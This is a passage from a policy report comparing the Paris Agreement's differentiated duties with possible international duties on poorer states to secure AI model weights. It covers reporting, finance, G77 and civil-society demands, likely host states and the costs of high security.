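The duty to set a date worked less well than the duty to name the gap. In nearly half the cases where a country used flexibility, it gave no time frame for improvement, although the rules require one. When countries did give a date, they mostly chose 2025 or their second report, due at the end of December 2026. The second reports will be the first real test of whether countries meet the deadlines they set themselves.

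Little happens to a country that misses a target it set. The agreement has a compliance committee, but it can only assist and advise. If a country consents, the committee can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in that country's reports, but in May 2026 it was still looking for criteria to identify them. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) explains that the parties must review the reporting rules by 2028. They could tighten the rules then.

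Officials who work with the system are more positive. According to workshop slides from PATPA, a partnership of governments on climate transparency, flexibility allowed developing countries to prepare complete reports despite their limited capacities (*Flexibility and improvement in BTR2*, 2026). This is plausible, because a country that had to meet every rule at once might have sent nothing. But nobody can observe what the same countries would have done without the exceptions, and some managed without claiming any.

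The comparison with weight security fails because a security gap can do permanent harm before it is closed. An emissions report that lacks four gases is still useful, and the country can add the missing figures later. If a data centre lacks controls on insiders, someone may copy the weights during the years in which the state is improving its security. Countries also publish their transparency reports, but a holder state that published its security gaps and the date it expected to close each one would help thieves, so it would have to declare them in confidence.

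### Participation

Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement and made a pledge. Self-chosen duties brought in China, India and the other large emitters that Kyoto's list had left out, which is the strongest argument for the Paris approach.

Participation in the actual work has been patchier. By the deadline for the first transparency reports, 86 parties had filed, according to Moosmann's count:

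| Group | Parties | Reported by 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I countries | 43 | 33 |
| Other countries that had to report by then | 77 | 40 |
| Least developed countries and small island states, which could choose when to report | 75 | 13 |

Of the 120 parties that had to report by that date, 47 did not. Ten of them were Annex I countries with decades of practice, so lack of means cannot be the whole explanation. Moosmann mentions slow approval procedures and technical trouble with the electronic forms, which the secretariat was still changing in December 2024. Many countries reported later. The Commonwealth Secretariat puts the total at about 132 by March 2026, and 91 developing countries had reported by June.

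The United States filed its report on time and then left the agreement. Donald Trump had first announced a withdrawal in June 2017, complaining among other things that the agreement let China keep increasing its emissions and that India had made its participation depend on foreign aid. The treaty's notice rules delayed that withdrawal until November 2020, and the United States rejoined under Joe Biden three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

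Trump's complaint in 2017 was close to the Senate's twenty years earlier, even though China and India now had their own pledges and the United States had chosen its own target. Replacing the list therefore did not settle the American objection. It did make the treaty more robust, since China, India and the European Union stayed in and the agreement kept operating without the United States, the largest historical emitter.

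### Ambition

The pledges fall far short of the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each October or November, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an estimate of the emissions gap, which is how far emissions in a future year would exceed the level consistent with the goal if countries met their pledges. UNEP's 2026 findings appear in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

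World greenhouse gas emissions reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. About two thirds of countries had submitted new pledges, which would cut emissions by 11–15% by 2035 if carried out in full. UNEP calculates that a 45% cut is needed for warming to peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Even if poor countries receive the support they ask for and meet their conditional pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes too high for that path and 6 billion too high to stay below 2°C.

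The figure of 16 billion tonnes is partly the result of a change in how UNEP measures the gap. UNEP concluded that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot, so it now measures the gap from a path that includes one. Measured from the path it used in 2025, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes.

The pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century, and existing policies for 2.8°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP projected around 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. The agreement may have contributed to the improvement, but so did solar and wind power, which have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. This evidence doesn't show how much governments would have done without the agreement.

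The UNFCCC secretariat assessed reports from 79 parties, with data up to 2022, and found that 50 had made initial progress towards their 2030 targets. But a country can be on track because it chose an easy target. When each country sets its own target, meeting it is weak evidence that the target is adequate.

Governments could have asked more of one another at COP31, the annual climate conference, in Antalya. It ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without an overall political agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put more of the blame on the European Union. Writing for the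 Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, they say many of these countries were ready to accept the text despite its weakness on finance.

Delegates at COP31 agreed on 36 agenda items, by the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But they could not agree on guidance about the features that national pledges should have, and postponed the matter to the next session. Eleven years after Paris, governments still disagree about how far common rules should shape a pledge that each country writes for itself.

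### Promised help

Article 9 keeps the old division between countries that give money and countries that receive it. Developed countries "shall" provide money to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change, and other countries may contribute voluntarily. The article doesn't say how much money is due or how much each country must provide. Countries promise a collective total through conference decisions, so when they fall short of it, no single government has broken a promise.

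Rich countries were two years late in meeting their promise of $100 billion a year by 2020. The OECD, whose members include most of the donors, counted $83.3 billion provided or mobilised in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. Much of this was loans, which the OECD counts at face value even though the recipients have to repay them. The charity Oxfam estimated that the real value of the 2022 money was at most $35 billion.

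Even the donors' own figures for climate finance do not match. In their transparency reports, 37 parties recorded a combined average of $63 billion a year for 2021 and 2022, while the OECD's average for those years was about $103 billion. The two sets cover different flows. For instance, the OECD also counts a large part of what development banks lend from their own resources. Developing countries complained in their reports that climate finance has no standard definition, which makes it hard to show whether a promise has been kept.

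In Baku in November 2024, governments set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries in the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources, the amount that many developing countries had wanted. As soon as the conference adopted the goal, India objected that $300 billion was far too little. The departure of the United States makes the goal harder to reach, and in early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $4 billion in outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN climate fund. In Antalya, many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, and the conference did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

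A weight security treaty would need much less money, so support for reporting is a better comparison. Article 13 requires support for preparing the reports and for building permanent capacity. Most of the money comes through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a multilateral fund, which provided about $14.9 million to Commonwealth countries for their first reports. The Commonwealth Secretariat found that the money often came late and was not enough for the poorest countries and small islands. Some countries had also applied late. Mauritius, which planned well, finished its report in five months.

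More than twenty developing countries nevertheless described the support as essential in the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). More than twenty also complained that it was fragmented and tied to individual projects, and that the GEF's long procedures caused significant delays. They relied on foreign consultants and a few trained officials, whose knowledge was lost when they left. If the money runs out between two projects, a country can file its emissions report a year late. But the guards and engineers who protect a set of weights have to be there every day, because a thief could wait for a gap in funding.

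## Who asks for differentiated AI duties, and on what grounds?

Civil society groups and at least one international report have explicitly called for applying the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI governance, and many governments have made related demands without naming it. Most ask for money, technology or a vote, and hardly any ask for permission to apply weaker safeguards to dangerous AI systems. None of these demands specifically concerns protecting model weights, so applying them to weights is an inference.

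### Three proposals

The most direct borrowing from climate law is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and staff of Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent contributed. According to the report, developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on the rules. It therefore proposes assigning responsibilities by each country's development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation", which presumably means the strength of its laws and regulators. An appendix lists two models for this: the UNFCCC's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, and the special treatment that the World Trade Organization gives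 its developing members.

The three measures can conflict. China counts as a developing country under the climate treaties but has some of the world's leading AI developers, so its development level could justify a lighter share while its technological capacity justifies a heavier one. A small Gulf state could have wealth and many data centres but few experienced AI regulators. The report does not explain which measure would take priority.

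The proposal also concerns AI governance in general, from deepfakes to job losses, and the report does not discuss the theft of weights. It proposes that "technologically leading developers" bear the responsibility for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, the most capable of their day, with some right of supervision for those affected. It also warns of a "barrel effect", in which a regulatory gap in a single country becomes a danger to all, as a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. Anyone who cited the World Internet Conference report to support a lighter duty to secure weights would have to address that warning.

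*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, bases duties on the hazard instead of the country. It proposes binding rules for a few extreme risks, namely loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Everything else would be left to voluntary cooperation or national choice. The binding rules would apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and had shown abilities well beyond earlier ones. This threshold is ten to a hundred times higher than the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

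Stauffacher uses bank regulation after the 2008 crisis as a model. Governments set common rules only for the banks whose collapse could bring down others around the world, and each country kept its own rules for the rest. Stauffacher argues that AI safety rules likewise "should follow what systems can do, not who built them". American, Chinese and European models with the same abilities would face the same obligations, which Stauffacher considers essential for rivals to negotiate.

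That is a hazard-based duty, although the paper does not list weight theft among its extreme risks. It would still spare poorer states much of the burden, because a high threshold leaves most countries with nothing to regulate. A country whose hospitals use a small translation model would have no duties under the binding rules, whatever its income. The strict standard would apply to a poorer state only once it held one of the few systems above the threshold.

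The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a proposal in 2024 that comes closer to a weight security duty. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, copied the structure of the climate regime, with a broad convention first and specific protocols afterwards, but did not copy its division of countries. Their safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

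| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until adequate safeguards exist |

National authorities could issue the second-tier licences, and the conditions could include enough cybersecurity to protect model weights against determined attackers. A core group of states might adopt the protocol first, but it should eventually apply to every country. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list equity and proportionality among their principles, but they use proportionality to mean that restrictions should match the risk of a system. They do not suggest adjusting the restrictions to a country's means.

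Poorer states would get some help. Where a country had no accredited body, an international agency would issue licences and carry out audits. This resembles an assisted duty, but only for the regulator's work. The agency would check whether a data centre was secure, but somebody else would have to pay for guards and equipment.

### Who names the principle?

An early proposal to apply the principle to AI concerned AI's effect on the climate. In *Common but Different Futures*, Ray (2022) worried that rich countries would write the rules on data centre emissions before poorer countries had joined the debate, and wanted to revive the principle to prevent this. The paper did not address safety or security.

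Civil society groups extended the principle to AI governance as a whole during preparations for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society organisations, asked governments in its submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to recognise common but differentiated responsibilities as a "ground norm" for international AI governance. It based this request on international solidarity and the need to make up for long-term harm from "extractivism" in the digital economy, harm it believes the Global South has disproportionately borne.

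In July the coalition repeated the demand with a network of groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The coalition has 45 member organisations and the network has 26, according to CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital governance. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists five demands, one of which is to apply the principle in AI cooperation. The full text, reproduced by the African digital policy organisation CIPESA (2026), proposes funding as the remedy, saying governments should make "global commitments to underwrite" AI infrastructure and models that people in the South would lead.

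Neither text asks for lower safety standards, and the Global Digital Justice Forum wants stricter ones. It calls for binding accountability rules instead of voluntary commitments, mandatory risk assessments before high-risk systems are used, and a precautionary approach to AI development everywhere. The coalition that most clearly invokes the climate principle is therefore unlikely to support a government that wants a lighter security duty.

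Governments have been more cautious with the phrase. The Group of 77 and China (G77) is a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that has defended the principle in climate talks for decades. It made five statements on the Global Dialogue between January and July 2026, and none of them mentions common but differentiated responsibilities. The bloc did use related arguments:

- In January, the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) asked that global discussions take full account of developing countries' needs, priorities and capacities, and come with finance and technology transfer.
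- In April, the G77 wanted the agenda to include a proposed Global Fund on AI, and travel support so that developing countries could attend.
- On 8 May, the G77 called for affordable access to computing power and foundation models, and objected to measures that restrict flows of technology. It added that voluntary approaches alone cannot deal with systemic risks.
- On 13 May, the G77 objected to "standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement".
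- At the Dialogue in July, the G77 accepted that safety, security and human oversight are essential, but asked for "concrete support to ensure that all countries can implement them".

The May objection could justify a lighter duty, since a country need not meet a standard that nobody imposes. The July request fits an assisted duty much better, because it assumes every country will implement the same principles. The bloc may not have noticed the difference, as its statements are about AI policy broadly and commit its members to very little.

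The South Centre, a Geneva policy research organisation that developing countries set up, does not name the principle either in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It asks for "interoperability, not uniformity", so that each country can write rules for local conditions. For weight security, two countries could use different guards, laws and equipment to reach the same RAND level, but this argument would not by itself justify different levels for the same weights.

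It is unclear why the G77 left the phrase out. Its members have different interests in AI, and China's are those of a leading developer. Members may also see AI mainly as an opportunity they are missing, which would make a principle for dividing up burdens of limited use to them. They are able to insist on the principle when they want it. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on how countries of the Global South could influence the governance of catastrophic AI risks, argues that the forcefulness of India and its supporters made a big difference to the Paris Agreement, which restated the principle.

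The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and its recurring themes included bridging AI divides and building capacity. It produced no binding duties that could be differentiated between countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) identifies the main result as a proposed "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator, and notes that it could not bind the United States or China.

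### What governments said at the UN in September 2026

Interest in AI has grown quickly at the UN. Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that raised it in September 2026, compared with five four years earlier, in a Reuters report carried as Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected remarks from the week's meetings:

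| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" |
| India | Each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem and develop its own models |
| Nigeria | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia"; AI can also improve health care, schools and farming |
| DR Congo | Supports a fund for building capacity, and links AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt |
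| Barbados | Every state should have the chance to shape the rules |
| South Africa | Africa must have a stake in writing the rules |
| Bangladesh | Wants technology transfer, training and affordable access |
| Türkiye | Wants a UN convention on AI |

In these remarks, no government invokes the climate principle or asks for a lower safety standard. The remarks are short extracts from long speeches, so a government may have said more elsewhere. But if exemptions had been a leading demand, they would probably appear in at least one extract.

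Nigeria's position would be the hardest to accommodate in a weight security treaty, because its government objected to treating AI mainly as a danger. A government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept a strict duty, even if others pay for it. Argentina's president went further and promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. He was defending freedom for innovators in general, which has little to do with fairness to poor countries.

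Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, accepted that frontier AI might need slowing but feared that a few countries or companies would use safety to control access to it. A duty to secure model weights would be open to this suspicion, since any security standard determines who may hold them. If only American and Chinese sites could pass, the rest of the world would depend on those sites, even if every requirement had a good technical reason. Equal treatment on paper would not remove the objection unless other countries also had a realistic way to qualify.

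UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared AI with climate change that week. According to Reuters, he used the comparison to argue that developing nations should have an equal voice on both and that governments should act together.

### Access in return for duties

Stauffacher believes most states will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the leading countries seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". A treaty would therefore have to offer access to AI in exchange for the new obligations.

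Stauffacher's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article IV promised them cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. Many people in the Global South think the second promise was poorly kept. Stauffacher concludes that an AI bargain will be credible only if the access it offers is real, funded and early. He suggests helping countries adapt open models to local languages and needs, pooling computing power within regions, and paying for open models as public goods. One example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose weights, data and training methods are all public.

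The kind of access a country gets to a model matters for weight security. A country can use a powerful model over the internet while the weights stay in a guarded data centre abroad. This creates no new copy to protect, but the provider can raise its price or cut the country off, which is the dependence that Pakistan and the G77 fear. An open-weight model removes that dependence, but its weights can no longer be protected, so open release suits models that a thief could do little harm with. Stauffacher's support for open models is consistent with his own threshold only if the models stay below it, or if experts find that those above it are safe to publish.

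A poorer country that held the weights of a dangerous model would have more control than remote use allows, and would also become a holder state. Several demands made in 2026 could lead to this. India wants nations to develop their own models, and the G77 wants access to foundation models, although it did not specify whether that includes the weights. Chatham House describes many countries as currently choosing between proprietary US systems and open-weight Chinese models. As long as these are the options, a government that wants independence has an obvious reason to choose the open model, however secure the closed one is.

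The bargain could also fail if it copied Article 4(7) of the UNFCCC and made a poorer state's duty to guard weights depend on receiving the promised help. Withholding the weights until someone has paid for a secure site would be much less dangerous, because if the help never came, the country would lack access but no weights would be left unguarded.

### Should those who created the hazard bear more?

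The argument from contribution rests on past emissions in climate law and on who built the dangerous models in the AI version. According to the civil society statement reproduced by CIPESA, a handful of US and Chinese corporations control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. Stauffacher finds that the means to develop frontier models are concentrated in the United States, China and Europe. Most poorer states had no say in whether anyone should build such systems.

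The argument from contribution is in some ways stronger for AI than it was for the climate. Industrial countries can plead that for most of their history they did not know what their emissions would do. The leading AI developers cannot plead ignorance, because they have published safety frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they expect. They are also few and easy to identify, whereas tracing responsibility for emissions requires reconstructing two centuries of coal use. But the argument would be awkward for the G77 and China as a bloc, because it would put China among the states with the greatest duties.

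The argument is weaker when applied to storing a model than to building one. Suppose a Californian company keeps a dangerous model in a poorer country, whose government welcomes the investment and never inspects the site, and a criminal gang steals the weights. The company created the hazard, but a duty to secure weights is meant to prevent theft, and the government contributed to the theft by failing to inspect. If the government did not know the weights were there, its share of the blame would be smaller and the company's larger.

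The Global Digital Justice Forum objects to different wrongs, namely badly paid data work, mineral extraction and the use of local knowledge without payment. If these complaints are sound, rich states and companies owe compensation whether or not any model is dangerous. Weaker security would be a perverse form of compensation, because an attack with stolen weights could harm the communities being compensated.

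Contribution therefore supports the claim that developers and the states that host them should pay more. It could also support requiring developers to keep weights out of places that cannot secure them, which would fit the World Internet Conference's view that leading developers should be responsible for frontier models. It does not show that a copy in a poorer country needs less protection.

Even getting governments to pay may be hard if payment implies fault. In 1992 the United States accepted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities for climate only on the understanding that it implied no liability. A fund that charged countries by national income might raise about as much money from mostly the same governments without asking them to admit fault.

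### Can a state owe what it cannot do?

The G77's objection to standards that countries lack the capacity to implement rests on the old moral idea that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. International law has a version of this idea. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) describes an approach that ties a state's duties to its capabilities, on the grounds that poorer states cannot provide health care or social security to the same extent as richer ones. It gives the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities as a major example.

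This argument comes closest of the four to justifying a lighter duty. If a government has no engineers who can test a data centre's defences, a treaty requiring it to test them will change nothing, and blaming it for failing seems unfair.

But a state that cannot guard dangerous weights can usually refuse to have them. Similarly, a person who cannot see well enough to drive safely has to let someone else drive. A duty to "protect these weights to the required level or keep them off your territory" is much easier for a poorer state to meet than a duty to build a highly secure facility. Health care is different because a government cannot choose to have no sick citizens. Nor could a poor country have stopped emitting carbon dioxide in 1992 without giving up electricity and transport.

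In 2024 RAND considered its highest security level impossible for anyone to achieve. If inability alone reduced the duty to secure model weights, the United States and its companies could have stored even the most dangerous model imaginable behind weaker defences, because nothing better existed. The protocol proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues instead forbids a system when adequate safeguards do not exist, in rich and poor countries alike.

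A country that turns data centres away loses investment and perhaps access to the best models, and sometimes refusal may not be a real option. The Global Digital Justice Forum complains that powerful states have "arm-twisted" developing countries into unfavourable digital trade and cooperation deals, and a government under such pressure may not feel free to refuse a foreign cloud company. It may also be unable to find out which models run on servers within its borders. A state's inability to refuse or to find out is a reason to blame it less if weights are stolen, and to put more of the duty on the company and its home government, which know where the weights are.

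A state's inability to meet a standard is also a reason to help it. Foreign inspectors and money may enable the state to comply, and once it has them, it can no longer cite inability as an excuse. The argument therefore supports a duty with assistance for states that hold dangerous weights, and no duty for states that keep them out. It would support a lower standard only if a state could not protect the weights, obtain help, or remove them. Even then, the lower standard would reflect what the state could manage and would not make the weights safer.

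### Should those who gain most pay?

Under the argument from benefit, shareholders, customers and governments that collect tax from AI companies would bear responsibility for a dangerous model even if they had no part in building it. The World Internet Conference reports that private AI investment in the United States was nearly twelve times China's in 2024, which gives some idea of where investors expect the profits to go.

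In CIGI's paper from that year, Cass-Beggs and colleagues expected market forces alone to leave a large share of the gains with the few people and organisations that control the most productive systems. They discussed a proposed "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate any profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world economic output. They thought companies would be more willing to make such a promise, and to keep it, if they made it before they had the money.

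A windfall clause would be a poor way to fund security, because its payments start only after a company has become enormously profitable, and a thief can steal the weights long before that. Charging the owner for protection as soon as a model is dangerous would be simpler, and the owner has its own reason to pay, since it has invested in the weights.

Poorer countries also gain from AI. The Reuters report cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4% over ten years under the right conditions. A country that hosts a data centre may also receive tax revenue and jobs, and perhaps cheaper access to AI. On this argument, it should contribute something, though far less than the model's owner. A rich Gulf state that earned a great deal from hosting would have to contribute a lot, however the climate treaties classify it.

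Benefit is a reason to charge those who profit, but it doesn't affect how much security a server needs. If anything, a poor state that gains little from a dangerous model has good reason to keep it out, because its people would bear a risk for someone else's profit.

### Do those left out of rule-making owe less?

In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven had joined them all. Most of the 118 were in the Global South. In the September debates, according to Jahangir and Hendrix, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that a technology that will affect every state needs rules that every state can help shape. At the Security Council, according to the Reuters report, the DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to countries simply receiving standards they had not had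 an adequate part in creating.

The complaint has support outside the governments that make it. CIGI's paper says that a small, unrepresentative group of people in high-income countries decides which AI systems to develop and release, and that this group lacks the legitimacy to decide for the world.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a poorer state left out of the negotiations on a weight security treaty can decline to join and owe nothing under it. That could be a serious gap if companies moved their models there. The states that want the treaty therefore have their own interest in poorer states' participation, apart from fairness.

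But a country has a duty to avoid endangering its neighbours even if it did not help write the rules. A shopkeeper should not store petrol next to a nursery, even if the town council never consulted him about its fire code. A government that knowingly leaves model weights unprotected puts people at risk in many other countries, including poor countries that also had no vote. Those countries were excluded just as unfairly, and they would bear some of the harm.

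Exclusion from standard-setting matters more as a warning that the rules may be badly designed. The World Internet Conference argues that when developed countries set the standards first, latecomers face higher costs of compliance and participation. In weight security, the draft standard for RAND's highest level already relies on US government building rules. An Indian or Kenyan engineer might find another way to stop the same attacker. The remedy is to let other countries help rewrite the standard and prove that their methods work. Rich states can also use the new version if it is cheaper and as secure.

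States that have no say in these decisions need one, along with enough money to take part. The G77 has asked for travel support and warned that small delegations cannot follow simultaneous meetings. Stauffacher wants funding for developing countries' officials and researchers to take part in technical standards bodies as well as UN meetings, and the South Centre wants developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation methods. None of this requires a lower standard for poorer states, and it would cost rich states very little compared with a secure data centre.

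## Which poorer states would owe these duties, and could they meet them?

With a threshold as high as Stauffacher's, most poorer states would have no duty to secure model weights. A poorer state would take on the duty only if a developer there trained a covered model or a foreign company brought one into the country.

Training takes far more hardware than hosting. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its top speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the lower end of Stauffacher's range, would take one chip about 2.9 million days, or 10,000 chips more than nine months. Running the finished model may take a few dozen chips, and storing it takes only disks.

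The states below are the likeliest candidates. All of them count as developing countries under the climate treaties.

| State | World Bank income group, 2025 | Likely route | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Upper middle | Its own developers | Very probably holds covered weights already |
| India | Lower middle | National models, foreign data centres | Hosting is likely to come before training |
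| Brazil | Upper middle | Foreign data centres, a planned supercomputer | Hosting is likely to come before training |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand | Upper middle | Foreign data centres | Depends on which models the cloud companies run there |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | High | Very large data centres built with US partners | Probably closest after China |

### States that train their own models

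China complicates the argument for giving poorer states lighter duties, because by income it was still one of them in 2025. Its companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so those weights need no protection from theft, but they keep others closed. China also has some of the world's most capable state hackers, so it could hardly claim to lack the expertise to stop similar attackers.

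India also has a funded plan, though a smaller one. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, budgeted at 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. In April 2025 the government chose a start-up, Sarvam, to build a national language model and promised it about 4,000 chips for six months. If all of them were H100s and ran continuously, they could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold.

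By late 2025 the mission had arranged access to more than 38,000 chips. In theory that many H100s could pass the threshold in under three months. But the chips are of several types, belong to different companies and serve many users, so India would have to decide to use them all for one model.

In July 2024, Brazil's government announced a plan to spend 23 billion reais (then about $4 billion) on AI by 2028, including on language models in Portuguese and one of the world's five fastest supercomputers. The supercomputer matters more here because most machines of that rank contain tens of thousands of advanced chips. A language model for public services would probably stay far below the threshold.

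Few other poorer states are likely to follow soon. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) points out that public debt is already high across much of the developing world, which leaves governments little room for costly AI industrial policies. He recommends that they help businesses use AI instead.

A threshold set in operations will also miss some models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If a treaty instead set its threshold by what a model can do, India or Brazil could become a holder state sooner than this arithmetic suggests.

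### States that host other people's models

The clearest recent evidence about hosts is the US Commerce Department's export rule of 19 November 2026, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The department thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up with someone else. Four of the five are middle-income countries, and the department is unlikely to have singled them out unless they were significant markets for these chips.

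Two American companies have opened data centres for their cloud customers in Southeast Asia: Amazon in Malaysia in 2024 and Thailand in January 2025, and Microsoft in Malaysia and Indonesia in May 2025. To run a model, a data centre must have a copy of its weights. Cloud companies list which models customers can use from each region, but they may process the requests in another country, so the lists do not show where the weights are. The weights of some advanced closed models are probably in middle-income countries, but it is much harder to say whether any of these models would meet a treaty's threshold.

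The November rule exempts companies with US headquarters from the new licence for the five countries, provided the exporter reports the shipments. An American firm can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. If the rule lasts, a US company may own both the building and the weights in the typical poorer holder state, and the government's main job may be to inspect.

### The Gulf states

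The Gulf states' own models have been modest. Falcon 180B, which an Abu Dhabi research institute released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 4% of the threshold. The institute also published the weights.

Gulf states will probably become holder states by hosting foreign companies' models before they train their own. In May 2025 OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. If OpenAI runs its best models there, the United Arab Emirates will hold weights that any serious proposal would cover. In November 2025 the US government also allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's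 newer Blackwell chips each. That many chips could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

The US government made the sales conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. However the climate treaties classify the two countries, both can afford to meet these requirements. But a wealthy host's own intelligence service might still try to access the weights, a problem RAND set aside.

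### What high security costs

High security takes a long time to set up. The draft level 5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues concentrates on what a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and the organisation. To meet that standard, a government must have a site ready before the weights arrive. If it learns in March that a covered model will arrive in June, it cannot have a level 5 site ready in time.

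Security also makes a data centre less useful. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for sites that run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. RAND believes operators could build such centres now with proven technology, but the centres would have few outside connections, fixed software and tight limits on who may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. They would not suit a poorer state that hoped to attract ordinary cloud customers.

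A host also can't simply buy the security tools that banks use. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, monitoring tools that work in office networks may not be able to handle the volume of data in an AI cluster. Operators also hesitate to shut down a cluster after a suspected break-in, because idle computing time is expensive. An operator with thin margins would be under more pressure to keep the cluster running.

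Staffing is the hardest cost to estimate. Guarding one post day and night takes about five people, which is cheap where wages are low, but engineers who can check whether a chip leaks secrets through its power use are scarce everywhere. The task force behind the level 5 standard has about 50 participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, says that important defences against advanced state attackers remain underfunded.

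Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme for the hardware, software, staff and buildings that level 5 requires. If the country with the leading AI companies needs a national programme to reach that level, Indonesia or Brazil is unlikely to reach it without help.

Designing a fund for poorer hosts would require knowing the cost of securing each site, but a dependable figure is hard to find. The level 5 standard gives some sense of the scale, since it is based on an attack costing up to $1 billion. India's whole AI mission was to cost $1.25 billion over five years, and its original budget set aside about 205 million rupees, or $2.5 million, for "safe and trusted AI". India did not plan that budget with such an attacker in mind. A defender need not spend as much as the attacker, however, since a physical cap on outgoing data may defeat a far more expensive attack.

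The owner of a large cluster could afford the same sums more easily. At 2025 prices, 50,000 H100 chips would cost about $1.6 billion. If strong security added a tenth to that bill, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the owner would pay an extra $160 million, which is nearly two thirds of a year's spending on India's AI mission.

A competent commercial operator in São Paulo or Kuala Lumpur could manage the measures at RAND's levels 2 and 3, such as guarded buildings, outside security reviews and controls on insiders, and a large American cloud company would bring its own security practices. At higher levels the host government matters more, because a company cannot easily hire a security service to vet its staff and warn it about spies.

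### What the cybersecurity index measures

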